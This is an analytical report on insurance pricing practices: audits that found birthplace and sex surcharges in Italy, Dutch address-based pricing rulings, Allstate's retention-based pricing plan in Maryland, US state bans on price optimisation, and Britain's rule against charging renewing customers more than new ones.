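Sex had a less regular effect. The median difference was zero, but the two averages were within five euros of each other in only 39 per cent of pairs. The woman's average was at least 187 euros higher than the man's in 5 per cent of pairs and at least 173 euros lower in another 5 per cent. Sex seems to have affected many quotes without consistently favouring women or men, although the EU ban had been in force for more than seven years. Some of the largest gaps came from missing quotes. In the 5 per cent of pairs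 where the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by most, the company that gave the man his cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84 per cent of the time.

Drivers who looked risky also received fewer quotes. Italian law obliges insurers to offer compulsory car cover to everyone, but 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. One company appeared in every search for residents of Milan and Rome, but in only 26 per cent of searches for residents of Naples. The number of quotes differed by only 0.17 on average between identical requests, so little of the difference can be due to insurers' systems responding too slowly, which is how comparison sites had earlier explained missing quotes to IVASS.

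Four of the nine companies did not appear to use sex or birthplace, so an insurer can evidently do business without them. A driver who compares prices can avoid part of the surcharge. This would explain why being born abroad raised the cheapest quote by less than it raised the average of the five cheapest.

To check that the comparison site had not caused the differences, the researchers requested 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website in December 2020, all for 32-year-olds with good claims records. Drivers born in Naples were quoted a median of 144 euros more than those born in Milan. For drivers born in Ghana or Laos, the median surcharge was 213 euros, and in one in twenty comparisons it was at least 1,116 euros.

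This insurer could not have estimated the risk of Laotian drivers from its own claims, because only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. It added the same surcharge for drivers born in Laos and in Ghana, which suggests that it had put both countries in one category. Foreign licences don't explain the surcharges either, because the form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the invented driver had arrived two years before getting a licence.

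### The insurers' replies and a second audit

Fabris and colleagues did not name the companies. An AlgorithmWatch reporter repeated the test for *Costly birthplace* and found that quotes from Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te varied with birthplace. Genertel, one of two insurers that replied, denied using birthplace and said that invented details could produce a price that did not match its databases. But both profiles in a pair are invented, so this could explain a difference between their quotes only if the database check depended on birthplace.

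Mps said that drivers registered away from their place of birth, such as a Neapolitan in Rome, were a lower risk because they drove less and on quieter roads. This implies that birthplace affects its prices. The same reasoning would justify a discount for someone who has moved to Italy from Ghana, but the audit found surcharges.

Machine learning may have little to do with these surcharges. Udo Enwereuzor, an adviser at the Italian non-profit COSPE, told AlgorithmWatch that he noticed the practice in 2002, when he phoned an insurer twice, gave a different nationality each time and got different prices. He later sued the insurer Linear, which stopped using the factor after a 2018 court decree. IVASS (2023) found that 27 per cent of the insurers it surveyed used machine learning in processes that directly affect customers, mainly to detect fraud, handle claims and predict which customers would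 leave.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* includes a second audit, run in January 2024 with 7,680 profiles. It replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, the countries of origin of Italy's largest African and Asian communities. Compared with a driver born in Milan, the median increase in the cheapest quote was 125 euros for a driver born in Morocco, 103 euros for one born in China and 29 euros for one born in Naples. The median increases in the average of the five cheapest quotes were 252, 128 and 113 euros, respectively. No pair of Milan-born and Morocco-born drivers had quotes within five euros of each other.

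These differences show that surcharges persisted more than nine years after the IVASS letter. They are larger than in 2020, but the surcharges may not have grown, because the countries and the mix of profiles had also changed. A 2021 EU directive forbids surcharges based on nationality, but its wording does not clearly cover birthplace, since someone born in Morocco may be an Italian citizen.

The second audit also varied education. The average of the five cheapest quotes was a median of 99 euros higher for drivers with no qualifications than for drivers with a master's degree. The researchers suggest that education may be a proxy for age, but this seems unlikely because the form already asks for the driver's age, which was the same for both profiles in each pair.

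### A letter after the house number

A man in The Hague paid 105 euros more than his neighbour for the same car insurance, apparently because he lived at number 83A and the neighbour at 83, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond had compared 31 insurers in the province of Utrecht and found that 17 used postcodes to set premiums for home or car insurance. Seven of those used the full postcode, including its letters, and three of the seven also used a letter after the house number. Van Bekkum and colleagues date the association's finding about house-number letters to 2022 and give 11B and 39A as examples.

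SNS Reaal, one of the three, declined to explain the difference, citing competition. Another insurer, ASR, said that premiums can differ within a street that has different sorts of housing. A letter in a house number may indicate a flat in a divided house, whose residents are more likely to park on the street, where cars are easier to steal or damage. If so, the letter is a proxy for parking, and anyone at 83A who has a garage pays too much. But nobody has published the claims data that would test this, and the 105-euro difference comes from a single pair of neighbours.

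Van Bekkum and colleagues object mainly to the customer's lack of control over such a factor, and less to its accuracy. People can choose a car that is cheaper to insure, but moving house to lower a premium is hardly realistic. When the television programme EenVandaag asked about price gaps within a street, the Dutch insurers' association replied that customers can easily request several quotes online. This reply is reasonable while only three of 31 insurers use the letter, but it would weaken if the letter predicted claims well, because competition would then push other insurers to adopt it.

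### Names and neighbourhoods in Britain

British insurers have faced similar complaints about ethnicity. Busca's *Algorithmic pricing in insurance* describes a test by the BBC radio programme *You and Yours*, which suggested that people with names common among ethnic minorities may get higher car insurance quotes than people with traditional English names. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, told a parliamentary committee that it was aware of serious concerns about race and ethnicity.

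The charity Citizens Advice found higher quotes in areas with more residents from ethnic minorities. The industry replies that the risk in those areas explains the difference. It could, because accidents, theft and repair costs vary by place. But area risk could not explain different quotes for two names at the same address if everything else on the form was identical.

Claims data for each area would help to settle the dispute. Suppose drivers pay 900 pounds on average in an area where most residents belong to ethnic minorities, and 650 in another. If claims and expenses per driver are 200 pounds higher in the first area, they explain all but 50 pounds of the difference. Insurers hold these figures, but outsiders usually have to rely on public measures of local risk. Fabris and colleagues cite an American study by Ong and Stoll (2007), who collected 836 quotes, varying only the postcode,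 and found higher premiums in areas with more poor or black residents after allowing for risk factors. Statistical audits of premiums by area, such as the test of 34 Illinois insurers in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, also depend on neighbourhood averages.

Pricing by area has long raised suspicion. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, American insurers and lenders began to divide cities by the race of their residents after the law barred them from using race itself. A federal survey in the 1960s found that many financial institutions refused to serve areas where most residents were African-American, a practice known as redlining.

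### Two Dutch rulings on where people live

The two Dutch decisions in the first section show how the law separates forbidden from permitted uses of information about someone's home. Van Bekkum and colleagues think the insurer Reaal may not have expected its exclusion of caravan dwellers from home insurance to count as ethnic discrimination. But because the equality body classed the exclusion as direct discrimination, claims data showing that caravans cost more to insure could not have justified it.

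Dazure, the company that wanted to charge more for life insurance in poorer postcodes, already took account of age, smoking and health. The equality body consulted experts, who confirmed that postcode and income predict life expectancy well. Because income is not a protected characteristic under Dutch law, the body allowed the pricing in 2014, even though it adds to the inequality that poorer people already face.

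A postcode surcharge can still be unlawful despite the life insurance decision. If most residents of a district share an ethnic background, charging more there may be indirect discrimination, which the insurer would have to justify. Lowering its costs or sparing customers paperwork can be a legitimate aim, according to van Bekkum and colleagues. But the insurer would also generally have to distinguish between customers in the least intrusive way and avoid disproportionately burdening the protected group. A car insurer that could measure theft risk by asking where customers park would find it harder to defend a surcharge on the whole district.

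## Allstate's retention model in car insurance

Allstate's reasons for using customer characteristics in pricing are partly on record, whereas quotes alone do not reveal an insurer's reasons. In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States, asked Maryland's insurance regulator to approve a plan that adjusted each customer's premium partly according to how likely the customer was to leave. When the regulator asked for more detail, Allstate supplied the current and proposed premiums of 92,792 policyholders. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the consumer group Consumer Reports later found the figures in a public database and analysed them.

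### From predicted renewals to prices

In price optimisation, the insurer estimates what each customer will cost in claims and expenses, then builds a retention model, which predicts how likely a customer is to renew at a given price. The insurer can fit this model to past renewals, using the price change each customer received and whether they stayed. The estimates are more reliable if the insurer has varied some prices at random. Otherwise, the customers who received large increases may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, many may have just had an accident, which would make rival insurers expensive for them too.

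In the last step, the insurer chooses the prices. Let *c* be the cost of serving a customer, *p* the renewal price and *r*(*p*) the probability that the customer stays at that price. The expected profit from the customer is:

*r*(*p*) × (*p* − *c*)

The insurer looks for the prices that give the highest total, within limits such as a minimum share of customers to keep or a maximum price increase for any one customer. The markup rule in the first section is based on the same trade-off between gain and loss, but has no such limits.

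Suppose an insurer has two equal-sized groups of customers. Each customer costs the insurer 500 a year and now pays 550, but people in the first group compare prices and people in the second rarely do. The retention model gives the following predictions.

| Renewal price | First group: share who stay | First group: expected profit per customer | Second group: share who stay | Second group: expected profit per customer |
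|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 90% | 45 | 95% | 47.50 |
| 600 | 40% | 40 | 92% | 92 |
| 650 | 20% | 30 | 88% | 132 |

Without limits, the insurer earns the most by charging the first group 550 and the second 650. It then expects to keep 89 per cent of its customers and earn an average of 88.50 per current customer. If it wants to keep at least 90 per cent, it has to lower the second group's price to 600, and it expects to keep 91 per cent and earn an average of 68.50. A ten per cent limit on each customer's price rise would lead to the same prices. Under either limit, the second group still pays 50 more than the first for cover that costs the same to provide.

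In a 2013 survey of 73 executives and pricing professionals at large insurers in the United States and Canada, 45 per cent reported using price optimisation and another 29 per cent planned to. Earnix, which ran the survey, sells price optimisation software, so it had an interest in making the practice look common.

### What Allstate proposed in Maryland

Allstate had developed a new risk model that it considered more accurate than its old one, and for some customers the two models gave prices that differed by thousands of dollars. The company proposed to move each customer's premium towards the price it had calculated under the new model, rather than charge that price outright. A factor it called Complementary Group Rating would set the size of the move, which varied between customers.

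The factor depended partly on two retention models. One estimated the probability that a customer would renew after receiving a renewal letter, and the other estimated the probability that the customer would leave partway through the policy. The first had 38 inputs. Some, such as the driver's age and credit-based insurance score, also help predict claims. Others, such as the last three changes in the customer's premium, are more obviously connected to how the customer reacts to prices.

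The individual factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823 and filled a table of 1,101 pages. The range suggests that Allstate multiplied the new model's price by the factor. If so, the highest factor would have produced a premium more than nine times that price.

Allstate identified each policy in the Maryland data by the oldest driver's sex and date of birth, the area, and the number of years with a previous insurer. The Consumer Federation of America found that the company had used the same details in Wisconsin to divide its customers into nearly 100,000 groups. A driver's exact date of birth is almost no more useful than their age for predicting how they drive, but combined with the other details it can identify a single household. The insurer can therefore set a price for that household using what look like ordinary rating factors.

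The table shows what the plan would have meant for six customers whose premiums The Markup published. All amounts are for six months of cover.

| Customer | Current premium | Change needed to reach the new model's price | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | $2,617 | +$568 | +$522 |
| Man, 32 | $814 | +$178 | +$39 |
| Woman, 42 | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 |
| Woman, 42 | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 |
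| Woman, 45 | $1,500 | −$807 | −$3 |
| Man, 36 | over $7,500 | −$3,772 | −$26 |

The two 32-year-old men lived in the same county, and each man's premium would have had to rise by nearly 22 per cent to reach the price the new model calculated for him. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20.0 per cent, from $2,617.42 to $3,139.87, and the second man's by 4.8 per cent, from $814.48 to $853.65. The first man would have paid about 99 per cent of his calculated price and the second 86 per cent. A difference in risk cannot explain this gap, because the calculated prices already reflected each man's risk.

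The men's increases were similar as percentages but not in dollars. The two 42-year-old women's premiums needed to rise by almost the same dollar amount, but the woman with the cheaper policy would have paid only $86 more, and the other $706 more.

Customers whose current premiums were too high under the new model fared worst. They made up 52.5 per cent of customers, and their premiums needed to fall by a median of $150.04 to match the model's prices. Allstate proposed a median reduction of $1.92, and no customer would have received a discount of more than half a per cent. One customer was paying $6,149.75 for cover that the new model priced at $1,795.52, and would have saved $5.83. Together, these customers would have missed out on more than $10.5 million in reductions in the first six months.

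### Inferring the rule from the prices

The filing listed the inputs to the retention models but not a formula that outsiders could check, so The Markup worked backwards from the proposed prices. In a simple regression, each additional dollar of current premium added 94 cents to the proposed premium, while each dollar of the new model's price added only 12 cents. The proposed price therefore depended far more on what customers already paid than on Allstate's best estimate of their risk. Any gradual transition from current prices to new ones would show some of this pattern.

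The regression fitted badly for 1,831 customers, about 2 per cent of the total, who faced rises of between 9.5 and 20 per cent. Everyone else's rise was about 5 per cent or less. All 1,831 were already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median of $860.49. The analysts then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80 per cent of the policies. They found that customers above that premium who also needed a rise of at least $381 would usually get the large increase.

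When they tested the tree on the remaining policies, it put 99.69 per cent of customers in the right category. This figure makes the tree look slightly better than it is, because anyone can predict a decrease by checking whether the new model's price is lower than the current one. But the tree also identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data. The boundary was not exact, since 200 customers in the whole dataset met both conditions but would have received increases of only about 5 per cent, including the 42-year-old woman who paid $1,885.

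The analysis shows which customers would have paid more, but not why the retention model treated them differently. The model may have predicted that people with expensive policies were less likely to leave. The data also left out the number of drivers on each policy, so some of the apparent big spenders may have been families with several drivers. That would change the description of who paid more, but it would not explain why the limit on their price increases was higher.

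Large rises disproportionately affected men, customers aged 41 to 62 and people living in postcodes where at least 75 per cent of residents were not white. The middle-aged group had the highest current premiums, so a rule based on the current premium could produce the age difference without using age directly. The evidence on ethnicity is weaker because it describes neighbourhoods, not individual customers. Older drivers lost mainly through the limit on discounts. Among customers aged 63 and over, 70.8 per cent were due a reduction, and their median reduction would have been $1.64 instead of $163.79.

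### Allstate's defence

Allstate's main argument was that sudden large increases would drive customers away. Gradual increases are a reasonable way to introduce a new risk model, and customers may welcome them. But this argument does not explain why customers due similar increases should have different limits, or why discounts should be limited.

In Maryland, Allstate's plan would have brought in more from increases than it gave up in discounts. The discounts averaged $2.46 for each of the 48,700 customers due a reduction, or about $120,000 in total. The 1,831 largest increases alone would have brought in at least $327,000, and there were more than 42,000 smaller ones. The need to offset delayed increases therefore does not seem to explain the limit on discounts. The figures also do not fit Allstate's argument, in a 2019 letter to Georgia's regulators about a later version of the plan, that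 its rate changes did not harm customers because they left total revenue unchanged. Even when total revenue stays the same, a change in prices can make some customers pay for others.

The limits would also have made the transition very slow if Allstate had repeated them at later renewals. A customer paying $1,200 for cover that should cost $1,000 would need about 18 years to reach the right price if the premium fell by 0.5% every six months.

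Allstate also told Georgia that its algorithm used only variables that state regulators had already approved. But a regulator who approves age or length of previous insurance for predicting claims has not thereby decided whether an insurer may use the same variable to predict who will tolerate a higher price. Rich Piazza, chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that the individual variables were less of a problem than raising a premium because the customer was unlikely to leave.

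One of Allstate's lawyers made a better argument about method, writing to regulators that the new system replaced an "ad hoc, judgmental practice" with consistent mathematics. A written rule is easier to examine than hundreds of informal decisions if the insurer discloses it, as the Maryland analysis shows. In most states, Allstate did not publish the customer-level figures needed for such an analysis.

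### Rejected in some states, approved in others

Maryland's regulator rejected the plan in May 2014, and Allstate never used it there. In its denial letter, the regulator objected that the company had not limited increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". Allstate maintains that it withdrew the filing, which is marked "withdrawn" in the public record, but a spokesperson for the regulator told The Markup that the company did so only after the denial. When Louisiana asked in February 2015 whether any state had disapproved the system, Allstate answered that none had.

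Florida's regulators objected to basing a premium on a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes", and Georgia rejected a later version in 2019. Utah and Colorado made Allstate remove its retention models. But in early 2020 public records in ten states still showed Allstate plans that mentioned one. Arkansas, one of the ten, explained that its law prohibited only discrimination based at least partly on race, colour, creed or national origin. New Mexico's officials did not know whether Allstate used a retention model there, because they had approved the company's filing without reviewing it.

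The Markup could not determine whether the plans in those ten states worked like the Maryland proposal. Allstate did not answer the journalists' detailed questions and called the reporting misleading because it concerned a plan the company had never used. The journalists had sent Allstate their statistical analysis and code before publication, but the company did not identify a specific error in the analysis.

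### California's list of permitted factors

California has stricter rules than most states on what insurers may use to price car insurance. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires premiums to depend mainly on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. Insurers need approval from the state's insurance commissioner before they change rates. They may add only factors that the commissioner has adopted by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. A retention score based on 38 variables would therefore not qualify as a rating factor.

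An insurer could still use what it knows about customers' loyalty to decide how much weight to give a permitted factor. Suppose claims data support a 20 per cent discount for very experienced drivers, but the insurer gives them only 12 per cent because it knows they rarely shop around. On a base premium of $1,000, each pays $880 instead of $800. The extra $80 reflects their reluctance to leave, even though the insurer has adjusted the premium only for driving experience, which the law requires it to use.

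Experts for the state regulator and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog accused Allstate of doing this. According to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*, Edward Cimini Jr., a senior actuary at the California Department of Insurance, studied internal documents and employees' depositions. He concluded that Allstate gave drivers with more than 39 years of experience smaller discounts than costs justified. He considered these drivers unlikely to shop around. The experts made a similar allegation about customers with clean records who held several policies with the company.

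Allan Schwartz, an actuarial consultant hired by Consumer Watchdog, estimated that Allstate had overcharged Californians by about $1 billion over a decade. Allstate denied ever using price optimisation in the state and pointed out that the department had approved its rating plan in 2011. The approval weakens the department's later criticism, but does not refute it if the reasons for the smaller discounts emerged only from documents the department had not seen when it approved the plan.

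The dispute had begun with a customer lawsuit in 2015. A federal court paused the case the following year and referred it to the insurance commissioner for an opinion, which led to the expert testimony. The parties later entered mediation, and Allstate settled for $25 million without admitting liability, 2.5 per cent of Schwartz's estimate. Settlements depend on the cost and uncertainty of a trial as well as the strength of the evidence, so the amount does not measure how much customers overpaid.

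Customers of Farmers Insurance made a similar claim in a 2015 California lawsuit, alleging that the company charged long-standing customers more because it expected them to accept the increases. The two sides settled in 2019. In Texas, a class action that followed the Maryland investigation accused Allstate of charging longer-standing customers more than otherwise identical newer ones, whereas the Maryland investigation had found that the size of the current premium mattered most.

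### From the 2015 white paper to state bans

Many of the state prohibitions follow a white paper that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, adopted in November 2015. The Markup reports that the NAIC found no agreed definition of price optimisation, but warned that some practices under that name could lead insurers to charge people according to their willingness to pay, whether they shopped around or even whether they complained. It suggested that commissioners issue guidance classing certain practices as unfairly discriminatory, including "retention adjustment at an individual level", a phrase that closely describes Allstate's Maryland plan. Eight months after the NAIC adopted the paper, Allstate told Ohio's regulators that it was using retention models in 23 states.

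By early 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C. had issued statements prohibiting price optimisation. Most states already had laws against unfairly discriminatory rates, so regulators could declare the practice illegal in a bulletin without new legislation.

Texas took this route in 2026. On 24 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas Department of Insurance to issue a bulletin on price optimisation, among other measures to make insurance more affordable. He announced Commissioner's Bulletin B0007-26 on 1 September. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas Insurers Warned Against Illegal 'Price Optimization' Practices* (2026) explains that the bulletin restates existing law, which forbids the practice for every insurance product the department regulates. The governor linked the measure to a 79 per cent rise in average home premiums over six years. Higher claims or rebuilding costs could also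 have caused that rise, so it is not evidence of price optimisation.

According to *Texas price optimization is unfairly discriminatory* (Sugrim, 2026), any difference in premium between two customers with the same risk profile is unfairly discriminatory under the bulletin's test, whatever the insurer calls its method. This makes it harder for insurers to avoid the ban by renaming a model. But read literally, the test would also forbid a lower price for a customer whose policy costs less to administer, while the governor's description of price optimisation allows for differences in expenses.

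Michigan's regulator had issued a similar bulletin in 2024, but lawmakers wanted the ban in statute. The bill's original text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026), defined price optimisation as varying premiums "based on factors that are unrelated to risk of loss". Its examples included using any measure of price elasticity and considering whether a customer was likely to shop around, cancel or complain.

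The Insurance Alliance of Michigan, a trade group, supported a ban in principle but told lawmakers that existing rules were working and that the bill might outlaw some competitive discounts. According to Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior* (2026), Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America replied that insurers might be hiding the practice under names such as "retention model" or "rating tier". He suggested making executives declare under penalty of perjury that a filing contained no price optimisation. Michigan was one of the ten states where Allstate's plans mentioned a retention model in 2020, which gives some reason to doubt that the existing rules were enough, although that was before the 2024 bulletin.

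The House narrowed the bill on 25 August 2026. Its amendments limited the bill to property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover, and removed a ban on using price optimisation "in any way" (MichiganVotes, *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98*, 2026). Under the new definition, a premium adjustment counts as price optimisation only if it reflects the customer's price tolerance and lacks actuarial justification. The Senate accepted the changes on 9 September, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the bill on 21 September. It took effect immediately (Santiago, *Michigan bans price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking*, 2026).

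The change could matter where claims data support a range of prices. Suppose an actuary could justify anything from $540 to $560 for two equally risky customers, and the insurer charges $560 to the one less likely to leave and less to the other. The original bill would have forbidden this because the insurer considered the customer's likely behaviour. Under the amended definition, the insurer could argue that both prices are actuarially justified. The Michigan ban, like the others, therefore requires the regulator to judge how an insurer arrived at a price, whereas under the British rule on renewals the regulator can compare two prices.

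West Virginia followed in October 2026, when its new insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, issued a bulletin on price optimisation. Hunter wrote that some insurers selling personal policies in the state "may be using" the practice, which the bulletin describes as varying rates according to factors other than risk, including the elasticity of demand (Rabb, 2026, *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*). Her office did not explain what prompted the warning.

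Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry association, responded that its researchers had found no US property and casualty insurer engaging in the practice. State Farm, one of West Virginia's largest property insurers, also denied using it. Such statements depend heavily on how the practice is defined. Allstate used the term "price optimization" in a 2011 filing for investors, but told Georgia's regulators in 2019 that its retention-based plan was not price optimization and that the term had no consistent meaning.

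Regulators may not be able to check the industry's statement from their own records. West Virginia was one of the 23 states where Allstate reported using a retention model in 2016. When The Markup asked state officials, they could find no record of a filing that contained one, but Allstate insisted that its West Virginia rating plan included one.

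## Renewal prices in British home and car insurance

Until 2022, British home and car insurers could use price walking, which means raising a customer's premium at each renewal because loyal customers are unlikely to leave. They may no longer charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The regulator can check this by comparing the two prices.

### How insurers found the customers who would stay

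The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), began a study of the two markets in October 2018, a month after Citizens Advice complained to the competition authority about loyalty pricing. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) focuses on the margin insurers add to expected claims and other costs. Only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business.

Most of the others combined several models. A conversion model predicted whether someone who asked for a quote would buy at a given price, and a retention model, like Allstate's, predicted who would renew. A lifetime value model then added up the income the insurer expected from a customer over several years, including income from extras such as legal cover, and subtracted the costs.

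An insurer could therefore profit from selling the first policy at a loss. Suppose a customer costs £300 a year and pays £260 at first, £330 at the first renewal and £360 at the second. If 80 per cent of such customers stay at each renewal, the insurer expects to earn −£40 + 0.8 × £30 + 0.64 × £60, or about £22 per customer. If only 40 per cent stay, it expects to lose about £18. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* reports that firms did not always offer regular switchers their lowest prices. This may be because the discount is profitable only if enough customers stay.

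The number of rating factors in firms' models ranged from under 50 to over 400. Firms set margins or final prices using factors such as the customer's web browser, the time of day and, for home insurance, where the customer shopped. A few firms treated automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay. But price walking did not require a sophisticated model. Insurers knew little about customers whose policies were no longer on sale, and some may have applied the same increase to all of them each year.

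For a typical level of risk, new car insurance customers paid an average of £285 and those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025). Across home and car insurance, about six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion that year, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

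In the FCA's consumer research, one in three high payers showed some sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience. This suggests that vulnerable customers were more likely to pay high prices only if the share was lower among other customers. The FCA also compared income groups directly and found that, among people with combined buildings and contents cover, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes.

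Insurers said they raised renewal prices mainly to recover what they had lost on introductory discounts. The FCA accepted that these discounts can intensify competition by letting firms bid for each other's customers, but argued that they can also weaken it if the people who pay more do not realise that their price is uncompetitive. Attracting new business cost the industry an estimated £2.3 billion a year, which customers ultimately paid for.

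### What the rule forbids and what it leaves open

The rule took effect on 1 January 2022 and covers home and motor insurance and any extras sold with them. If an insurer would quote someone £400 as a new customer, it may charge that person at most £400 to renew. If it also gives new customers a £50 discount, the limit falls to £350. Premiums can still rise with the cost of claims, provided the price for an equivalent new customer rises too. Other new rules made it easier to cancel automatic renewal and required insurers to show that their products offered fair value.

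Insurers can still set prices for new customers according to willingness to pay. If two new customers each cost £350 to insure, the insurer may quote one £380 and the other £440 because the second seems less likely to compare prices. It may then charge each customer the same price again at renewal. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* confirms that the pricing rules do not restrict how firms set margins on new business. The fair-value rules require the price to be reasonable relative to the product's costs or quality, which is a much looser test than comparing two prices. Competition is the main restraint, because an insurer that wants to charge loyal customers more must now quote the same high price to people who are shopping around.

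The rule also bars firms from using proxies for loyalty (factors that correlate closely with how long customers have stayed) when the result is systematically higher margins for long-standing customers, even if unintended. That goes further than the NCOIL model act, which covers only the intentional use of a proxy.

Average margins can nevertheless rise the longer customers stay, even when no individual's margin does. Suppose an insurer earns £20 a year on each of 100 price-sensitive customers, half of whom renew each year, and £60 on each of 100 others, nine in ten of whom renew. The average margin is £40 among new customers, £46 among those who renew once and £51 among those who renew twice. The FCA allows this if the firm can justify its approach, but a model that used a proxy for loyalty could produce the same pattern. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator has to examine not only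 the two prices but also how the insurer sets its margins.

### Prices before and after the rule

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the rule's results in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule, though an outside economist reviewed the work. They collected policy records from 16 home insurers, with about 80 per cent of the market, and 13 motor insurers, with about 57 per cent. The records covered roughly a tenth of each firm's customers from January 2019 to March 2024, and 96 per cent of the motor policies were for cars.

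| Average price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, the gap between average prices for existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because prices for new customers rose. The average price for existing customers stayed level while expected claims per home policy rose by 49 per cent, so existing customers still gained relative to costs. The remaining gap does not prove that price walking continued, because the two averages cover different people with different homes.

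In motor insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices widened from £20.76 to £109.19, with new customers paying more, and the FCA counts this as a success. It reasons that existing customers are a much lower risk on average, partly because they have more driving experience. Suppose new customers cost £400 to insure and existing ones £320, and both pay £450. The insurer earns £50 on each new customer and £130 on each existing one. If it earned £50 on both, existing customers would pay £370, £80 less than new ones. Price walking can therefore occur even when both groups pay similar prices, and ending it should open a gap.

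A wider gap could also mean that new customers had become riskier, so the margins are better evidence. Before the rule, expected margins rose with the number of years a customer had stayed. Afterwards they rose much less in both markets. However, several firms changed how they estimated claims during the period, and the margins don't account for some customers costing more to serve, such as those who prefer the telephone.

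The FCA's supervisors also investigated firms whose data suggested price walking. They found that most breaches were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. They found no evidence of deliberate avoidance.

### Separating the rule from inflation

These price changes do not show whether the rule made insurance cheaper overall. The pandemic had reduced traffic and motor claims before the rule, and repair costs rose sharply after it. Insurers reported that the cost of paint rose by 16 per cent and spare parts by 11 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2023. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

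They instead compared policies that firms had price-walked heavily with policies price-walked little or not at all. They grouped the records by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, which gave about 15,000 groups. For each group large enough to analyse, they estimated how much the margin, as a share of the price, rose for each extra year a customer stayed. A group whose margin rose from 10 to 13 to 16 per cent would score 0.03, and one whose margin stayed at 10 per cent would score zero. If the rule lowered prices, prices in the groups with the highest scores should have fallen most relative to other groups.

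The researchers estimated that the rule lowered motor insurance prices by £6.63 per policy (95 per cent confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59), about 1.5 per cent of the average price before the rule. They found no significant effect on home insurance, where their estimates pointed to higher prices for two of the three types of cover and lower prices for the third. They suggest that this might be because competition is weaker in home insurance, where the ten largest firms have about 80 per cent of the market, compared with 65 per cent in motor, or because the method missed a small effect.

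Multiplying £6.63 by 27.9 million motor policies gives a saving of about £185 million a year. Over ten years, with later savings discounted, this comes to £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance, which is inside the range but well above the central estimate. It had also forecast £1.7 billion for home insurance, for which the evaluation reports no saving. The ten-year figure depends on the effect lasting, and the effect was measured over little more than two years.

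The motor result is also fragile. The FCA ran four other versions of the analysis, which kept more of the extreme prices, added control variables or measured price walking more simply. All four estimated a fall in motor prices, but none of the falls was statistically significant for customers as a whole. The motor result's confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each group's price-walking score as exact when the score is an estimate.

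The comparison could be biased in either direction. Once rivals stopped offering cheap first-year deals, firms that had never price-walked could raise their own prices, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Many firms said they had changed their pricing before January 2022, which would hide part of the effect. Comparison sites sold 42 per cent of the policies in the more heavily price-walked groups and 5 per cent in the others, so a change in prices on those sites could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Before the rule, however, prices in both kinds of group followed similar trends.

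In motor insurance, new customers' prices fell in the heavily price-walked groups relative to the others. This doesn't fit the FCA's explanation well, because the end of introductory discounts should have raised them relative to the others. The main evaluation omits separate results for new and existing customers because the method makes them hard to interpret. The evidence that insurers reduced price walking is much stronger than the evidence that the average customer now pays less.

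### Bargain hunters and thinner cover

People who switch often have lost some of the cheapest deals. New customers' average prices rose by 26 per cent in home insurance and 24 per cent in motor insurance, partly because claims costs rose. Chan and colleagues had no data on income, so they could not tell who gained and who lost. Some poor households that searched hard for a low price may be paying more, while some wealthy people who never shopped around may be paying less.

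The FCA also expected customers and firms to save money through less switching. The share of home policies that customers did not renew fell only from 26 to 25 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and the motor share rose from 39 to 40 per cent. Recent customers left slightly more often and long-standing ones less often, as the FCA had predicted. The evaluation still includes expected savings of around £1 billion from changes in switching, but this figure repeats the original forecast and does not measure the time or money saved.

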